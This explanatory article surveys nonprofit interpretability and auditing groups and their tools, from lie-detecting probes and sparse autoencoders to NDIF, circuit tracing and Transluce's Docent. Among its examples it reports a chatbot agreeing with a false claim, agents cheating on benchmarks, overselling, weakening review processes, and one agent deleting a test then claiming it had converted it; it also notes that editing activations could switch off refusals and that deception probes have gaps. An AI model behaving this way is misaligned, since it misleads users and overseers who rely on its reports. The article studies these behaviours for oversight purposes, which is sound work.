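# Nonprofit interpretability labs and independent auditing of AI models

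## What interpretability and model auditing are, and who does them outside the AI companies

Interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside an AI model produce its behaviour. In model auditing, outsiders check an AI company's claims and safety practices against stated criteria. A small number of nonprofits and university teams do one or both on models that other people built.

Both interpretability researchers and auditors outside the AI companies have less information about a model than its developer does. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, has the model itself, records of its training and testing, logs of its use, and staff who remember which worrying results led to fixes and which did not. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model, or a regulator deciding whether it is a concern, mostly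 has a chat interface and a safety report written by the developer. Most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a developer does give outsiders more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them and examine their internals for as long as they like. The strongest models of 2026 are not open-weight.

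### Inside a model that gives a false answer

Suppose a user types, "I'm fairly sure Sydney is the capital of Australia. That's right, isn't it?" and a chatbot agrees. When someone asks plainly for the capital of Australia in a fresh conversation, the same chatbot answers Canberra every time, so the false answer doesn't come from ignorance. People in the field do say that the model "knows" the truth, but here the word should mean only that the right answer is available in the model and that the model gives it under other conditions.

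A language model is a long calculation. It cuts text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds using fixed numbers set during training, called weights, of which there are often more than 100 billion. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. The last layer turns its activations into a probability for each possible next word. The weights are identical in the two conversations, so apart from the software's random choice among likely words, whatever changes the answer from Canberra to Sydney has to show up in the activations.

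A probe is a small model that tries to detect from a chatbot's internal activations whether an answer is a lie. To train one, a researcher collects several hundred honest answers and several hundred false ones to questions the chatbot can answer correctly. For each answer, the researcher records the activations at one layer, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers h₁, h₂ and so on. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a multiplier for each number and a constant b, then computes score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the answer as a lie.

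In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on small open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters and more than 90% on versions of those models trained to reason at length. The team then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and trained a new probe on what was left. They found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carried the signal, so an auditor who has found one "lie direction" should not assume it is the only one.

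High accuracy on a balanced test can also make a detector look better than it is. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to give them on 1%. At the 2% setting, a monitor that reads a million innocent turns a day would raise 20,000 false alarms daily.

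In the same experiment, the researchers used a workaround typical of outsiders. The transcripts came from Google's Gemini, whose weights are secret, so the researchers replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detects how another model represents a transcript, and misses anything that exists only inside Gemini.

Every lie-detecting probe also assumes that the model has some internal feature that switches on whenever it deceives, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains. That assumption would fail for an enormous lookup table that held a reply to every question, copied from a real chatbot. The table would give the same user the same false answer, "Sydney", but it would have no internal state of lying for a probe to find. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, and nobody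 can tell in advance where.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require its user to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in h. Training rewards the network for rebuilding h accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers hope the few active features will mean something to a human reader. In the Sydney conversation, they might be "Australian cities", "the user is confident" and "agreeing with somebody".

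There are far too many features for people to write those labels themselves. One set of features for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has about 16,000. Decode Research, a group that builds interpretability tools, planned to produce pages for 40 million features and to label them by asking a model such as GPT-4 what each one was about. These labels are machine-generated guesses based on examples, so they need testing.

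Researchers can test whether a feature affects an answer by changing the feature's strength. If turning down "agreeing with somebody" makes the chatbot answer Canberra again, the feature helped cause the false answer. A probe's score alone shows only that the two are correlated. A reader of Transluce's founding letter described using the nonprofit's software for a similar test, on single neurons instead of autoencoder features. The open-weight model Llama had claimed that "berry" contains no letter r. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities (apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees), suppressed them, and got the correct answer of two. This is one user's anecdote about one word, but it is a fair illustration of the work.

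Finally, auditors can read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they reply. If it reads "the capital is Canberra, but the user seems attached to Sydney, so I'll agree", a reader can tell without a probe that the model is giving an answer it has identified as wrong. But this text is itself a model output, so it can leave out what mattered, and developers often hide it from customers.

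### Access, evaluation and audit

How much of this work outsiders can do depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see only outputs. That is enough to establish the behaviour in the Sydney case, because the evaluator can ask the question a thousand times, with and without the mistaken hint and for different countries, and count the answers. It is a poor way to find out why the model behaves that way. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of the output words. These might show that Canberra gets 99% on the plain question and still gets 45% after the hint, which would mean the model came close to answering correctly even when its reply was wrong. White-box access lets an evaluator read the weights and activations, which is necessary for running a probe or a sparse autoencoder on the model itself.

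People mostly agree on what black-box and white-box access mean, but not on grey-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count limited access to activations as grey-box and say black-box access may include the chain of thought. Brundage and colleagues classify the chain of thought as grey-box, along with samples of internal logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but no view of the model's internals. A business that uses someone else's model typically has this kind of access, while an outside regulator starts with black-box access. A developer could therefore truthfully announce "grey-box access" under three different arrangements, so it is more useful to know which signals the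 evaluator received.

Time and background information matter too. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

News reports often confuse evaluations with audits. An evaluation measures a model's behavior. It might find that a chatbot endorses a user's false claim in 12% of trials. An audit checks whether a company's claim is true or whether the company meets a standard. Suppose the developer has said that the rate is under 2% and that it would delay a release if the rate were above 5%. An auditor would want to know whether the developer ran that test on the version it shipped, whether anyone dropped unfavorable trials, and who had the authority to delay the release. Finding out may take a new evaluation, but it also takes documents and interviews. Brundage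 and colleagues' list of evidence for auditors includes board minutes, computing records, casual conversations with employees and model weights. Interpretability can supply evidence for an audit, but a good audit of a company's release decisions might not use interpretability at all.

### How the sector arose

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted a model to study and hoped to build an open replica of OpenAI's GPT-3, when almost no large models were public. It released several large models, incorporated as a nonprofit in early 2023, and shifted towards studying how models learn as other groups began to publish model weights. Its Pythia models come with saved copies from many points in training, so researchers can look for when a behaviour appears.

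Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up what parts of a model respond to, began in the summer of 2023. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site was for a time a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. It collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 it dropped the game to serve researchers. That May, Northeastern University (2024) announced a $9 million federal grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets academics remotely run experiments on the insides of large open models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) said academia did not have this capability.

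Meanwhile, other groups were testing closed models with the developers' cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, its word for AI systems covertly pursuing goals their makers did not intend. According to its *About* page, it tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024.

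Transluce tried to join the two lines of work in its founding letter of October 2024. It argued that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because their commercial interests conflict with the task. It proposed to build open tools, test them publicly on open-weight models so that others could find faults, and only then take them to the companies and to governments. One reader asked how this would work on models such as GPT-4o, whose weights outsiders could not get. In practice the stages overlapped. Transluce's *Research* pages list a study of a pre-release OpenAI model from within six months of the letter and, by September 2026, investigations of stray AI agents on American and Canadian government websites.

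The newest organizations set rules for the others. In December 2025, Transluce launched the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, and AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) followed in January 2026. Its cofounder Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, calls it a think tank for making audits effective and universal. He says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", though it plans some pilots.

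The table gives each organisation's position in late 2026. The last three rows are there for contrast.

| Organisation | Legal form | Founded | Main output | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | US charity, 501(c)(3) | 2024 | Tools, evaluations, incident investigations | Open weights; public products; some pre-release models |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit | 2020; incorporated 2023 | Open models, datasets, test software | White-box, on its own and other open models |
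| Decode Research | Project under a host, Ashgro Inc | 2023 (Neuronpedia) | Neuronpedia; SAELens, for sparse autoencoders | White-box, on open-weight models |
| NDIF | University project with a federal grant | 2024 | Shared computing for experiments on model internals | White-box, on open-weight models |
| METR | Nonprofit | 2022, as ARC Evals | Measurements of AI agents; risk assessments | Through developers, with some embedded staff |
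| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | 2023 | Tests for scheming; monitoring products | Through developers, often before release |
| AVERI | US charity, 501(c)(3) | 2025 | Research on auditing; pilot audits | By arrangement, for pilots |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Network chaired by Transluce | 2025 | Standards for evaluators | None of its own |
| Goodfire | Venture-backed company | 2024 | Interpretability research and software | Through customers and partners |
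| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | 2023 | Model testing and research | Pre-release, by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body | 2023, under another name | Model testing and standards | Pre-release, by agreement |

Apollo's entry is the one most likely to be out of date in other lists, because older ones call it a nonprofit. Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. It said that a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand for its work at scale. It took venture investment to build products that monitor AI agents. It also set aside two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission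 first, though one of those seats won't exist until the board grows. One of the best-known independent testers of frontier models therefore now has investors, but whether that compromises its findings is a separate question.

Neuronpedia's *Decode* donation page lists Decode Research as a project at Ashgro Inc, while Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* name a company, Neuronpedia LLC, as the website's operator. The two are compatible, since a hosted project can run its website through a company, but "nonprofit" only loosely describes the whole arrangement.

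Goodfire has been an interpretability business from the start. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among Goodfire's investors. METR avoids such ties by refusing money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. The government institutes depend on neither donors nor customers. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. A network of these institutes has finished its first guidance on best practice, which the UK institute, AISI (2026), presents as support for outside evaluators.

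People in and around these groups hold five views on outside scrutiny. One favors public tools for open-weight models, because anybody can repeat a finding on them. Another is that outsiders should investigate using public traces, without asking the developer's permission, as Transluce did with the stray agents. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that meaningful testing needs evaluators embedded in the companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted this arrangement in agreements they announced that October and November. AVERI wants auditing to become a profession with graded levels of assurance and a body that audits the auditors. Sceptics doubt that nonprofits can hold companies of this size to account under any of these arrangements.

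## The case for public tools that open up open-weight models

Anyone can look inside an open-weight model without a company's permission. If a researcher reports that one feature makes Llama agree with false claims, a sceptic can download the same weights, rerun the code and see whether the result holds. Students can learn on the same models, and anyone with a new method can compare it with the old ones. Supporters of public tools want shared software that makes this work easy. They expect methods to be more trustworthy when many outsiders have tried to break them than when only a developer's own staff have used them.

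*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) makes the argument at the greatest length. David Bau, one of the Northeastern University computer scientists behind NDIF, wants an arrangement between closed and open models, in which many people can examine and alter a model's internals on a shared machine but nobody gets their own copy. He argues that closed models leave the largest systems to a few companies' researchers, so society will be slow to notice and explain problems that nobody anticipated. But a company can't recall an open model. After Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, people used it to make child sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to stop them.

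Being allowed to download the biggest open models doesn't help most academics much. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. The median newly released open model was 2.7 times the size of the median model in a research paper in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times the size by 2024. These figures are rough because the papers all came from one review's citations. Hardware is probably a large part of the explanation, since experimenting on a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory spread over several machines.

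### Running an experiment on somebody else's machine

Researchers write their experiments for NDIF with NNsight, a free programming library for reading and changing a model's activations. In one example experiment, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, but the code for a much larger one would look almost the same.

Given the words "The Louvre is located in the city of", the model answers Paris. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the model has already identified the landmark by layer 5. The researcher runs a second prompt alongside the first, "The Colosseum is located in the city of". At layer 5, the code copies the activations at the end of "Colosseum" over the activations at the end of "Louvre":

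h₅(Louvre) ← h₅(Colosseum)

The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model outputs "Rome", although the prompt still contains "Louvre". Those few thousand numbers therefore held all the information about the landmark that the later layers used. Researchers call this activation patching. With the chatbot that agreed about Sydney, they would copy activations from the plain question into the conversation with the hint, one layer at a time, to find where the hint takes effect.

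The experiment goes through NDIF like this:

1. The researcher writes the swap in ordinary Python, inside a block that opens with a `trace` command. One line copies the activations, and another marks the model's final output with `.save()`.
2. NNsight doesn't run those lines straight away. It records them as an intervention graph, a map of operations that plugs into the model's own sequence of operations. A "getter" connection carries a value out of the model and into the researcher's code (here, the output of layer 5). A "setter" connection carries the changed value back to the point where the model resumes.
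3. The setting `remote=True` tells NNsight to write the graph out as a text file and send it to NDIF. The researcher's laptop never holds the weights, only a skeleton of the model that lists the shape of each part.
4. NDIF routes the file to a server that already has the model in memory. If several GPUs share the model, each one receives the whole graph and handles its own slice of the weights. The server runs the model and performs the researcher's operations at the marked points. The shared weights stay as they were, so the next user gets an unaltered model.
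5. NDIF sends back only the saved values. In this case those are the scores for each possible next word, and the laptop reads "Rome" off them.

The graph can't contain a loop. Nobody can use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 has finished by then.

NNsight's developers have since changed the second step. According to NNsight's *llms.md*, a guide for AI coding agents, the library now takes the researcher's code out of the block and runs it in a separate thread, which waits whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. An ordinary `if` statement can therefore depend on real activations. The ban on loops remains as an instruction to access layers in order, and code that accesses layer 5 and then layer 2 will hang or crash. NNsight's package page in November 2026 still lists the feature that matters most here, which is that the same code works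 with a model on a laptop or, with one extra setting, with a model far too large for the laptop.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a machine reserved for one user and then through NDIF. The times are in seconds.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
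| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The NDIF paper concludes that remote execution is faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and up, but this is true only if loading time is included. The patching itself was slower over NDIF at every size tabulated, mostly because of the time spent sending messages back and forth. With Llama 70B, a user saves 43 seconds at the start and then loses about 0.4 seconds on each run, so after roughly 115 runs a private machine is faster overall. A laboratory that already owns the hardware has little reason to switch for speed, and the service is for people who couldn't load the 70B model at all.

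A second test compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over many volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at plain text generation. NDIF was much faster at interventions, because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer for editing and back again. In a third test, up to 100 simulated users requested activations from Llama 8B at the same time. The median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled requests one at a time. How many people NDIF can serve, and on which models, therefore depends on how much hardware it can get.

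### Could the same interface open a closed model?

NNsight can't reach the models that most people use, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. They think companies could remove it. Since the researcher sends only a graph and gets back only saved values, a developer could put the same interface in front of its own model. Outsiders would then have nearly everything white-box access provides except the weights themselves. Anthropic's internal system for inspecting large models remotely, Garçon, is a partial precedent, but it runs whatever code a user sends it, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

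A developer would worry first about theft. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at the usual precision, and Bau points out that legitimate experiments need only small downloads. If a host capped downloads at 10 gigabytes a day across all users, copying the weights would use up the entire allowance for 200 days, which an attentive host would notice. Bau also proposes contracts that forbid extraction, and neutral hosts that don't compete with developers or users, starting with the service that NSF funds.

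A cap on downloads doesn't limit what people do while they are connected. Someone who can edit activations can try to switch off a model's refusals, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues themselves warn that people could use such transparency to exploit a model's vulnerabilities. A company would therefore want to choose who gets access. NDIF already has a mild version of this restriction, because users can reach only models whose providers have granted them access through Hugging Face, the main website for distributing open weights. The proposal would give outsiders far better access than a chat window does, but they would again need the permission that public tools were supposed to make unnecessary. A company would also have to agree to the proposal first, and NDIF's website still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as offering only black-box access.

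### Feature dictionaries and their labels

NNsight lets a researcher change any activation, and feature dictionaries help narrow down which ones to change. Many of these dictionaries are sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce the activations at one point in a model using only a few active features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a close relative, the transcoder. It also uses only a few active features, but it predicts a block's output from its input, so it learns to imitate a step of the model's calculation. Both kinds often have at least 32 times as many features as there are activations. Two free libraries for training them are SAELens, from Decode Research, and Sparsify, from EleutherAI.

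Training produces features that are identified only by number. EleutherAI's researchers built the best-known open software for labelling them, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The software runs the model over a large body of text and stores the passages that activate each feature. A language model reads some of those passages and writes an explanation of the feature, which is then scored. In detection scoring, for instance, a language model is given the explanation and a set of sentences, and predicts which sentences activate the feature. If "Australian cities" is a good label, the model should pick a sentence about Perth but not one about Paris.

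Some features are activated by text with no obvious pattern but clearly affect what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring evaluates these by changing the feature and testing whether the effect on the output makes sense. Decode Research released its own labelling method for a similar reason. That method also uses the words a feature promotes, which helps it recognise features that make the model say a particular word (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*).

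Checking the label on a model's feature costs more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used EleutherAI's software to label 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B. Writing the labels cost about $5, and checking them cost $45. At those prices, the 40 million features that Decode Research planned to label would cost about $370,000 to label and another $3.3 million to check. Language models have become cheaper since, but the higher cost of checking still gives anyone running a public catalogue a reason to skip it.

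That matters because the labels are often wrong. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the bottleneck has moved from finding features to describing them accurately, and invented meanings and overly broad descriptions are common in automatic labels. Hanna and colleagues add that researchers haven't settled on how to evaluate labels. A public dictionary at least lets a sceptic see the passages behind a label and disagree with it. Whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model really uses is a separate dispute.

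Most people will encounter these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, which now lets visitors search more than 50 million features and similar directions and hosts over five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. Without writing code, a visitor can type in a sentence, see which features activate, strengthen or weaken one, and read the altered reply. Since May 2026 the site has also offered natural language autoencoders, which translate activations directly into sentences. Anthropic trained the first two, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each user can make 120 free requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. That is enough to explore a few conversations, but a systematic study would need a higher limit.

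### Tracing a path from the question to the answer

Circuit tracing tries to connect a model's active features to show which of them produced the answer, which a list of the features alone doesn't show. Anthropic developed the method on its own models, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free code for applying it to open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, led the work on the library, circuit-tracer, in collaboration with Decode Research.

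Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a second part (the MLP), which processes the information at each word. Circuit tracing puts a transcoder in place of every MLP. It then freezes the attention patterns, along with some rescaling steps, at the values they took for this particular prompt. With those frozen, the input to each feature is a plain weighted sum of earlier features, and the software can calculate exactly how much each one contributed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the contribution of a source s to a target t as:

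A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of an "Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5. The attribution graph is the full network of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the candidate answers. It includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders did not reproduce. The software then removes weak connections, and a person groups similar features and names the groups.

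Hanna and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin, which suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital. They tested this by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and raising California features to ten times their original strength, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely output, at 30%.

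Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, ran similar tests in a web browser. Suppressing the Texas features made the model name Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" features made it answer "Texas". Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof, which seems right because a multiplier of −4 is a very large change. The tests show that these features can control the answer more clearly than they show how the model normally reaches it.

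The graphs have other gaps. Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, and where much of the influence passes through error nodes, the graph may miss the important mechanism. Each graph covers one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues know of no method for merging many of them into an account of how a model does a task. When Lin wrote in August 2025, Neuronpedia's version accepted only 64 tokens, enough for the question about Sydney but not for an AI agent's working session. But in April 2026, Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* circuit tracing that covers attention, using work by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai.

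Outside researchers have used the library. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models prepare for words they haven't written yet, used circuit-tracer's interface to find the circuits involved. Another group extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which handles images as well as text. Hanna and colleagues' version worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open software had stopped at 2 billion. Neuronpedia reported in January 2026 that a later release works with any model in Hugging Face's standard format if someone supplies the transcoders.

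### How much of this is a gift from the developers?

AI companies often pay to train those transcoders, though the projects differ a good deal in how much they rely on a company.

| Project | What it makes public | Who maintains it | What it gets from AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight and NDIF | Code; remote use of preloaded models | Northeastern University team, with NSF funding | Open weights |
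| EleutherAI's libraries | Code for training, labelling and tracing | EleutherAI | Open weights, though it has models of its own; the tracing method |
| SAELens | Code for training sparse autoencoders | Decode Research | Open weights; some methods |
| Neuronpedia | Website, programming interface, code and data | Decode Research | Open weights; many of its dictionaries; some funding |
| circuit-tracer | Code; trained transcoders | Anthropic fellows and outside contributors | The method and much of the labour |
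| Gemma Scope 2 | Trained dictionaries for Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind | Everything |

Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind, is the largest contribution. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, covered Gemma 2. The second, released in December 2025, covers the base and chat versions of every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, with up to a million features in the widest. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. That is about 20,000 times as much data as Neuronpedia hosts, and a nonprofit probably couldn't afford it.

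The company can also stop making these tools. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the interpretability team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, though it hopes the community will find these ones useful. Google has since released Gemma 4, but in autumn 2026 Neuronpedia's catalogue listed no Gemma Scope for it. The sparse autoencoders it did list for Gemma 4 came from David Chanin, one of SAELens's developers. An individual with good free software had filled part of the gap, though on a much smaller scale.

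Developers also decide what outsiders can examine. Google DeepMind releases dictionaries for Gemma but keeps Gemini closed. Anthropic has shared its methods, and Neuronpedia lists it as a funder, but the public demonstrations run on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, not on Claude. Both sides gain from this arrangement, although a cynic would say that the companies get free research while keeping their products out of view. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research shared what they had learned about circuit tracing, and four teams divided the work of building and testing eleven kinds of transcoder. Lin thinks this work would have been burdensome and slow for one team alone.

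Two things limit the dependence. First, a developer can't easily take back what it has released. Neuronpedia's code and data carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify them, so they would remain available even if a company lost interest and stopped contributing. Bau considers this permanence a danger when a powerful model is released, but for tools it is a protection. Second, public and charitable money can pay for substitutes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training transcoders that span several layers and for drawing attribution graphs, acknowledges support from Germany's research ministry, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also credits computing provided in part by the Canadian government and corporate sponsors of the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto.

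### A tool is not an oversight body

None of these projects can demand documents, delay a release or fine anyone, so someone who wants AI companies held to account might fairly ask how a Python library would help.

Bau replies that audits should come from a "living ecosystem" of scientists and companies who keep improving their understanding of AI and watch its effects on society, rather than serve as "static gates". A fixed set of tests catches the problems its designers thought of, and Bau expects the worst ones to be new. Such an ecosystem needs common standards, so that people can share experiments, and people who know how to do them. Bau also describes the NSF-funded service as a pilot. The standards that let academics experiment on open models would later form the basis for safety audits, and a regulator could run its own version of the service.

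The part of the case about people and methods holds up reasonably well. A beginner can trace the Dallas circuit on a free Google computer. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire made a two-part video course on attribution graphs, and training programmes for new safety researchers teach with NNsight and the Gemma Scope dictionaries. If a regulator obtained white-box access to a frontier model tomorrow, it could hire people who had practised on open models and who would bring software whose faults were already publicly known.

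The reply is weaker on checking companies. Anthropic's researchers first reported the Dallas-to-Texas-to-Austin pattern in models that outsiders can't open. Anyone can now find the same pattern in Gemma, which is a good reason to take the method seriously, but work on Gemma can't confirm what Anthropic reported about its own model. Members of an ecosystem also study what interests them or what a funder will support, and none of them has to examine the model that a hospital has just bought.

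## The case for investigating models from outside, without the developer's permission

Anyone with an account can test a closed model without its weights by sending it questions and recording the answers. Businesses that use AI agents, which work through tasks by running commands and searching the web, have long transcripts of what the agents did. Some agents also leave traces on other people's websites. Supporters of outside investigation think investigators can already learn a great deal from this material. They also see an advantage in uninvited investigators having no agreement with the developer about what to publish.

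Transluce has built much of its work on this view. In a fundraising appeal, it proposed publicly using AI to understand AI. Chatbots and agents produce far more text than people can read, so other models have to do most of the reading.

Transluce also accepts invitations from developers, and has a pilot inside OpenAI, but accepting an invitation can restrict how it discloses what it finds. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, Transluce normally tells the developer first about a security hole in a public system, and generally publishes within 60 days. For flaws in behaviour, such as flattery or deception, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. The policy makes an exception for privileged access, where a non-disclosure agreement may prevent Transluce from following these practices at all.

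### Reading transcripts by the thousand

Docent is Transluce's software for searching and comparing agent transcripts. A user asks a question in plain English, such as which of an agent's successful runs involved cheating. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes how a coding agent turns the question into a short program, or plan, with two kinds of step. A query step picks transcripts from a database, for example 200 runs that passed the test. A reading step gives each transcript to a language model with written instructions, and the model returns a score or a short judgement with links to the passages it relied on. The user sees the whole plan and can correct it before any reading starts.

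Transluce tried this on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real software fixes. GPT-5.5 scored successful runs from 1 to 10 for suspicious behaviour, and within about 15 minutes Transluce had found cases of cheating. The approval step, where users check the method in advance, matters because a coding agent analysing data alone may misread it or pick examples that support its conclusion, and the mistake won't be visible in the final answer. Users can, however, switch approval to automatic, which removes this check. The UK government's institute, AISI, released a comparable free tool in October 2026. AISI's *Transect* (2026) warns that AI judges can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers need to look at the supporting passages themselves.

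Transluce's comparison of two OpenAI models shows what Docent adds to a benchmark score. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. On its official leaderboard, GPT-5.1 Codex seemed worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, scoring 36.9% to the older model's 43.4%. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes how Transluce reran the benchmark, found a larger gap of 11.4 points, and looked for the cause.

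Docent paired each failed run by one model with a successful run by the other on the same task, which gave more than 100 pairs. A language model explained each failure, and a second round of analysis looked for patterns across tasks. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes such as corrupting files. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to start something slow, like a large installation or a training run, and run out of time. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. The benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points.

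The timeouts are good evidence that the leaderboard was partly measuring speed. The 7-point lead is weaker evidence that the newer model was better, because dropping every task with a timeout leaves the tasks on which the slower model happened to be quick. A fairer test would rerun everything with a longer limit. Transluce published the transcripts and the steps, so anyone who doubts the explanation can run that test. The investigation took under an hour.

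Benchmarks are artificial, so Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used Docent on about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Zhang's team wrote detailed instructions for a judge model to detect overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more finished or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a review process without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert and then said it had converted the tests.

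| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The SWE-chat figures come to roughly 95 and 86 sessions. The rate differs between the columns and clearly depends on whose sessions they are, so "2%" is not a fixed property of coding agents. The data also can't be used to rank models. Each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions, and Zhang cautions that comparisons between them are unreliable.

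### A minimum rate for behaviour too rare to catch

Transcripts only contain behaviour that has already happened. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in one out of every 10,000 replies to some ordinary-looking prompt. A tester would have to guess the prompt, then collect about 30,000 replies to it for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If a million people sent the same prompt, about 100 would get the harmful reply.

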